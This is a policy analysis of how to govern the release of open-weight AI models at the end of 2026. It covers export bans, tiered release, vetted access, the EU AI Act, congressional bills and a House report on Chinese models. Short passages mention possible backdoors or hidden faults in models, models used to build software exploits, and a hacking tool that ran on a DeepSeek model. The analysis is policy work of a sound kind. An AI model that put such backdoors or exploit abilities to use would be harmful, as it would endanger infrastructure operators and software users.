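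The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin still considered the scope of both the controls and the registration duty unsettled, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

Chinese companies had already begun to change what they release. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had presented its newest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models. The draft ban may have influenced these decisions, but Alibaba also has commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself, and Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models would soon be able to do real harm.

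### What fewer Chinese releases would change

If China held back its best weights, the effect of an American ban would depend on the rival. Suppose an American model is four months ahead of the best model inside China, and Chinese companies publish only models that are six months behind their own best. Banning the American model would then delay China by at most four months, because Chinese laboratories could still use their own private models. It could delay Iran or North Korea by up to

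4 + 6 = 10 months

as long as China did not share its private models with them.

The same change would make an American ban more harmful to everyone else. A Brazilian company that could no longer download the best Chinese model would have more use for an American one. American publishers would have an unusual chance to win back foreign users, which they would lose under a ban. China's draft therefore strengthens the case for an American ban if the concern is smaller hostile states, but weakens it if the aim is to compete with China for users.

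### Is a short delay worth the cost?

The most predictable effect of a ban would be the loss of foreign users. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models. The American Conservative says that export restrictions can work for a while, but that rival suppliers tend to stay once customers have found them. A Lawfare essay calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

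These arguments are more convincing about a broad ban than about a ban on one exceptional model. They also assume that American companies would otherwise publish good models regularly. The Manhattan Institute says that American open releases have been one-off events that other developers cannot plan around, and that this is a chief reason so many choose Qwen or DeepSeek. A ban would make this existing problem permanent.

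A ban would also hurt research. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work, needs the weights, so researchers would have to do more of it on Chinese models or ask American companies for access. Companies in the United States might also rely more on Chinese models, unless the government restricted those too. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" in that dispute. If Washington both banned the export of American weights and restricted Chinese models, Americans would have few sources of strong models to run on their own machines.

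The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that a few months can be enough to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. If a new model can find thousands of flaws, delaying the release of its weights by four months covers that period with a month to spare, while releasing them on the first day gives defenders no head start. The delay matters because even weaker models already help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

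If the ban applies to every new model, the rival stays four months behind for as long as the lead lasts, rather than being delayed once. The lead may grow if the model also speeds up research. A laboratory whose staff work one and a half times as fast with it would do six months' work in four. However, that advantage would go to the developer and its partners, and only if they used the time well. Defenders gain nothing from the delay if they never get access to the closed model or don't repair the flaws.

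For models like gpt-oss, a ban would have lost users and research without measurably delaying rivals. The argument for a ban is much stronger when a model is months ahead in a skill such as hacking, defenders can use it first, and the government has a list of repairs to make. At the end of 2026, the models that fit this description are closed, and their developers already keep the weights private for commercial reasons. A ban would make a difference only if a company decided to publish the weights of a model that strong.

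## Which rules stop short of a ban?

Narrower rules could require publishers to test an unusually capable model before releasing its weights, delay the release, or limit who gets the weights. Other proposals would restrict where people may use certain models, without regulating publishers.

| Rule | What it could prevent | What outsiders could still inspect | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
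| Tests before release, with tiers | Publication of models that fail | Every model that passes | A testing institute, with someone able to refuse a release |
| Weights for vetted researchers only | Misuse by the public, unless a copy leaks | The weights, if they get approval | Whoever approves the researchers and guards the copies |
| Delayed publication | Attacks before defenders are ready | Everything, but later | The developer, or a regulator that sets the date |
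| Disclosure and audits | Careless or secret testing | Test results and safety plans, as well as any published weights | Auditors and a regulator |
| Limits on government and infrastructure use | Harm from a faulty model in a sensitive system | Everything | Purchasing officials and contractors |

### Release by tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model only after showing it is safe enough. Weak models would face few conditions, stronger ones would need better evidence, and some might never qualify.

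Testers would begin with specific threats, such as an attack on a power grid, and measure how much the model helps an attacker. The developer could then present a safety case, which is a precise claim about safety, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The UK's AI Security Institute promotes this method. The claim might be that the weights would not substantially help a novice make a known virus, even after fine-tuning for that purpose. The evidence would come from tests on a deliberately modified copy of the model. In the argument, the developer would have to explain why a real attacker could not do much better than the testers, which is difficult when attackers have years to try.

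Özcan and colleagues do not say what result a model needs in order to pass. They want AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. But specialists may disagree. In 2025 the US National Academies studied AI tools for designing biological molecules, while RAND studied general language models. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without a lot of human expertise, but RAND considered the danger much more urgent. An institute that relied on RAND would probably set a stricter threshold.

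It is also unclear who would make the final decision on releasing a model. Developers now decide for themselves, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues want enforceable standards but do not name a body that could overrule a developer. In the United States, such a body would be running a licensing system, which would need deadlines and quick judicial review to have a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

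Their principles could lead to a scheme like the one below. Its categories are only illustrative, and "serious" and "substantial" would need numerical thresholds.

| What testers find after trying to make the model dangerous | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| It adds little to existing open models and stays below a fixed danger level | Publish the weights |
| It finds serious software flaws that other open models miss | Publish after defenders have had a fixed period to use it |
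| It gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon | Let approved researchers study it, and sell filtered hosted access |
| Nobody can control the danger even with filters and monitoring | Keep it inside the company |

The first row needs a fixed danger level as well as a comparison, or a series of small steps could take open models past any limit. Better safeguards might eventually move a model up the table. Özcan and colleagues mention tamper-resistant training and weight encryption, but consider both too immature to rely on. They also accept that the most capable models may one day fit no safe open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

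The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, suggests protecting specialised data. The data needed to fine-tune a model for a dangerous purpose is often harder to get than the model itself. Controls on that data would still let developers publish model weights, but would do little about dangerous capabilities a model already has.

### Weights for vetted researchers

Özcan and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers copies of models that are too risky to publish but useful to science. Their examples of this kind of access are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds health data on volunteers. Both check applicants and require them to keep the data secure.

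The difficulty is that one leak is enough to make a model public, as Meta found with its first Llama model. Suppose each researcher with a copy has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* researchers, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 5% for 50 researchers and 63% for 1,000. A programme large enough to replace open publication would therefore probably not keep the weights private for long.

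In a sandbox, researchers analyse and perhaps fine-tune the model on a host's computers without receiving the weights, which reduces this risk. The host would have to pay for the computers and watch for attempts to copy the weights.

Vetted access would work better if an outside body chose the researchers, because a developer that approves its own inspectors can turn away its critics. Whoever chooses them, vetted access does not help a hospital that wants to run a model privately or a startup that wants to build on one. It therefore keeps much of the safety benefit of open weights but almost none of their effect on competition.

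### Waiting until defenders are ready

A developer can also give the model to defenders before publishing it. This suits software flaws, which companies can often repair within the usual 90-day disclosure period.

"Until defenders are ready" is a poor legal test because some hospitals will always be running old software. A workable rule would set the length of the delay, name the groups that get early access, and require a regulator to give reasons for any extension. It would also need to reach small maintainers, whose code large companies use but who may have no staff to fix it.

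Delay is less useful against biological threats because defenses such as better screening of DNA orders or new vaccines could take years, longer than a 90-day delay would allow. If the danger is serious enough, a short delay would not make it safe to publish the weights.

### How the EU treats open models

The EU's AI Act regulates developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. It exempts open models from some duties unless they pose "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

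| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open model, no systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Waived | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
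| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To get the waiver, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must also let anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidance rules out licences that require large users to make a separate agreement, so Moonshot's Kimi K3 would probably not qualify.

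The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the short-lived American control on closed weights. K3 would pass 10²⁵ operations after about 16 trillion training tokens. Alibaba used more than twice as many for its Qwen3 models, which are smaller than K3, so K3 very likely exceeds the Act's threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it can still try to persuade the Commission that the model is not dangerous.

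Developers do not need permission to publish under these rules. A developer that tests its model properly and reduces the risks can release the weights, and outsiders get a summary of the training data that many developers would otherwise withhold. But some duties are poorly suited to open models, because a developer cannot report incidents it never hears about or obey an order to recall the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code that accompanies the Act takes account of the difficulty of monitoring open models and places more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning users about risks.

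### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed American proposal. It grew out of a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026, and they introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the bill would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations check their work.

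Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the more detailed June draft, which defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come through a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful action by the model without meaningful human oversight. Auditors would have checked the largest developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Developers would also have had to disclose the risks they had assessed before releasing a model.

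These duties would presumably apply to both open and closed models, because they depend on what a model can do and who trained it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the draft covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Meta would have had to comply, but a startup could have published an equally dangerous model without an audit. The revenue threshold makes some sense for hosted models, since small companies usually have fewer users, but less for open weights, because a small company's weights can spread as widely as a large one's.

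The bill as introduced also seems weak at stopping a bad release. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of competing licensed auditors, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." For open weights, waiting until then could easily be too late.

By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns open weights specifically. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first, though Trahan could reintroduce it when her party takes control.

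The Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators want to make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also want to let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, they had published no text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

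A power to block releases would be more useful for open weights than for hosted models, which a company can withdraw later. But the draft would apply only to models with "the most advanced capabilities". If that means the best models available at the time, a developer could avoid the law by waiting to publish a dangerous model until better ones existed. A fixed danger threshold would prevent this, although the government would have to keep justifying the threshold.

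Another bill, apparently the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, is friendlier to publishers. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes it as promoting American open-source models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. More American models might reduce dependence on China, but promotion alone would not make them safer.

### Anthropic and the software industry

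In a March 2024 policy post about third-party testing, Anthropic said it thought most AI systems of the time, perhaps all of them, were safe to release with open weights. But it expected that developers might have to publish less at the frontier if models became much more dangerous. In its view, a developer that wanted to release a model capable of serious misuse would have to train it to resist that misuse and make sure that fine-tuning could not undo the training. Anthropic also suggested warning affected parties before a release, as security researchers do before they reveal a flaw.

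This position is conditional in theory, but nobody has found a way to make safeguards reliably survive fine-tuning, so for now the conditions would amount to a ban on publishing a sufficiently dangerous model. The conditions would also suit Anthropic commercially, since it sells hosted access and competes with open models. The post predates Mythos and K3, so it does not show how Anthropic would judge a particular release at the end of 2026.

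The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, is more concerned about losing access to open-weight models, and in early December 2026 it urged lawmakers to preserve it (Dille, 2026). It said companies across industries benefit from the models, partly through lower costs. The July industry letter, which Microsoft (2026) also published, makes a similar argument about startups and public institutions.

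Hendrix lists the alliance among the supporters of the June draft. The alliance's two positions are compatible, because a business can accept audits of the largest developers and still want to download models. Such a business would have more reason to object to a rule that blocked releases.

### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had begun the investigation in April. The committees requested documents and briefings from three companies, received classified briefings, and consulted federal agencies, researchers and AI developers. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the committees also examined whether American businesses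 had to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen in a customer service agent. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Airbnb's chief executive called the model "fast and cheap". Airbnb told the House committees that closed models gave it less flexibility.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and disclosed this only after the model's release. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

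DoorDash, a food delivery company, had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) quotes the company's precautions. DoorDash treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, including actions the model proposes. It also checks file hashes, accepts only secure file formats, and uses several overlapping safeguards.

The House Homeland Security Committee gives five main findings:

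- American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open model competes well enough on those terms.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply its training data.
- China is deliberately using open models to make other countries dependent, and its developers have started trying to make money from that dependence.
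- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The evidence for the second finding seems strongest because all three companies gave similar reasons for their choices, but three companies are too few to show how common the models are. Uren adds that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August, although OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American companies.

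The fourth finding has some support in Chinese policy. The report cites a government instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The instruction shows what officials want, but companies also publish models to win customers and attract developers.

The committees are less specific about security. Yeni Şafak notes that the report did not show that the models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have faults that are hard to detect. The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot check.

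Jones describes another worry, that American companies might share large amounts of data with Chinese AI firms. That could happen if they bought hosted access from China. Running downloaded weights on their own machines would not share data unless the surrounding software sent it elsewhere.

The report has better evidence about attackers. It says an American developer found in September that Z.ai's newest open model was comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. It also cites public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

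### What the House committees recommend

Smalley (2026) counts 12 recommendations in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The largest is a national programme to produce American open-weight models. Mint reports that it would combine public computing power, shared testing tools and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This access would amount to permitted distillation, so closed developers would have to agree to help their open competitors, or Congress would have to require them to.

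The committees would also prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop companies from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. Other recommendations cover sharing threat information, investigating AI-related cyber incidents and punishing illicit distillation.

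An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product, much as a food label lists ingredients. This would help enforce the other rules, because a federal agency buying a coding tool built on Composer 2 might otherwise not know it was using a Chinese model.

### Do limits on government use answer the risks?

Such limits would help with hidden faults and hijacking where the consequences are worst. A power company that cannot rule out a backdoor has good reason not to let the model control its equipment. The drawbacks are fairly small, because other companies and researchers can keep using and inspecting the same weights.

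American purchasing rules would do nothing about attacks like the one in South Korea, since criminals do not follow them, and they would not stop distillation. They would reduce the government's dependence on Chinese models, but a private company would still prefer a Chinese model if it were good enough and much cheaper.

The rule would also need to define a Chinese model. Nous Research's Arete-27B, for example, is an American model made by retraining Alibaba's Qwen. Excluding every model derived from a Chinese one would also exclude those whose makers have repaired known faults, while exempting derived models could make the ban easy to avoid. Precautions like DoorDash's do not need this definition, because they protect against faulty models from any country.

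In a July letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee quoted, the chairmen asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". This seems a better aim than treating every Chinese model alike. The Centre for Future Generations proposes something similar for Europe, where governments could favour European open models for cybersecurity and public services but still buy closed ones when they are clearly better.

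More testing would help officials decide where limits are necessary. Just Security argues for gathering evidence about Chinese models rather than banning or ignoring them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. CAISI took about a month to publish its findings on GLM-5.2. Three days might be enough to warn users about weak safeguards, but not to search thoroughly for a backdoor.

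### One American release

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company wants to publish a model that matches the best closed model of six months earlier, roughly Anthropic's Fable 5. Because Fable shares its underlying model with the more restricted Mythos 5, an open equivalent without safeguards might give everyone abilities Anthropic had reserved for approved partners. The company would first have to find out whether its model matches Fable in hacking as well as general ability.

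Under a tiered system, testers would fine-tune copies of a new model for hacking and biology and compare them with K3 and GLM-5.3. If the new model added little and stayed below the fixed danger level, the company could publish it. If it was much better at attacking software, defenders would get it first. If it substantially helped novices make a biological weapon, only approved researchers would get access to the weights.

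A 90-day delay might give defenders less than 90 days of extra time. If Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by four to eight months, they either reached this model's general level in the past two months or will reach it in the next two. Delaying its release until March would then give defenders at most two months before a comparable open model appeared. The gain could be larger if the model had an unusual hacking skill that Chinese developers had not matched.

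The model would almost certainly exceed Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, so the company would have to meet the duties for systemic risk, but it could then publish. The June version of the FRONTIER proposal would require disclosure and audits if the company's revenue exceeded $500 million, but not permission to publish. The Senate draft could let the government block the release, unless its drafters decided that a model six months behind no longer had "the most advanced capabilities".

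The House committees' limits on Chinese models would not affect the release, and the company could be a candidate for their proposed programme of American open models. That programme should fund the hostile fine-tuning tests as well as the training, because a smaller developer might otherwise skip them. As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to run these tests before posting the weights.
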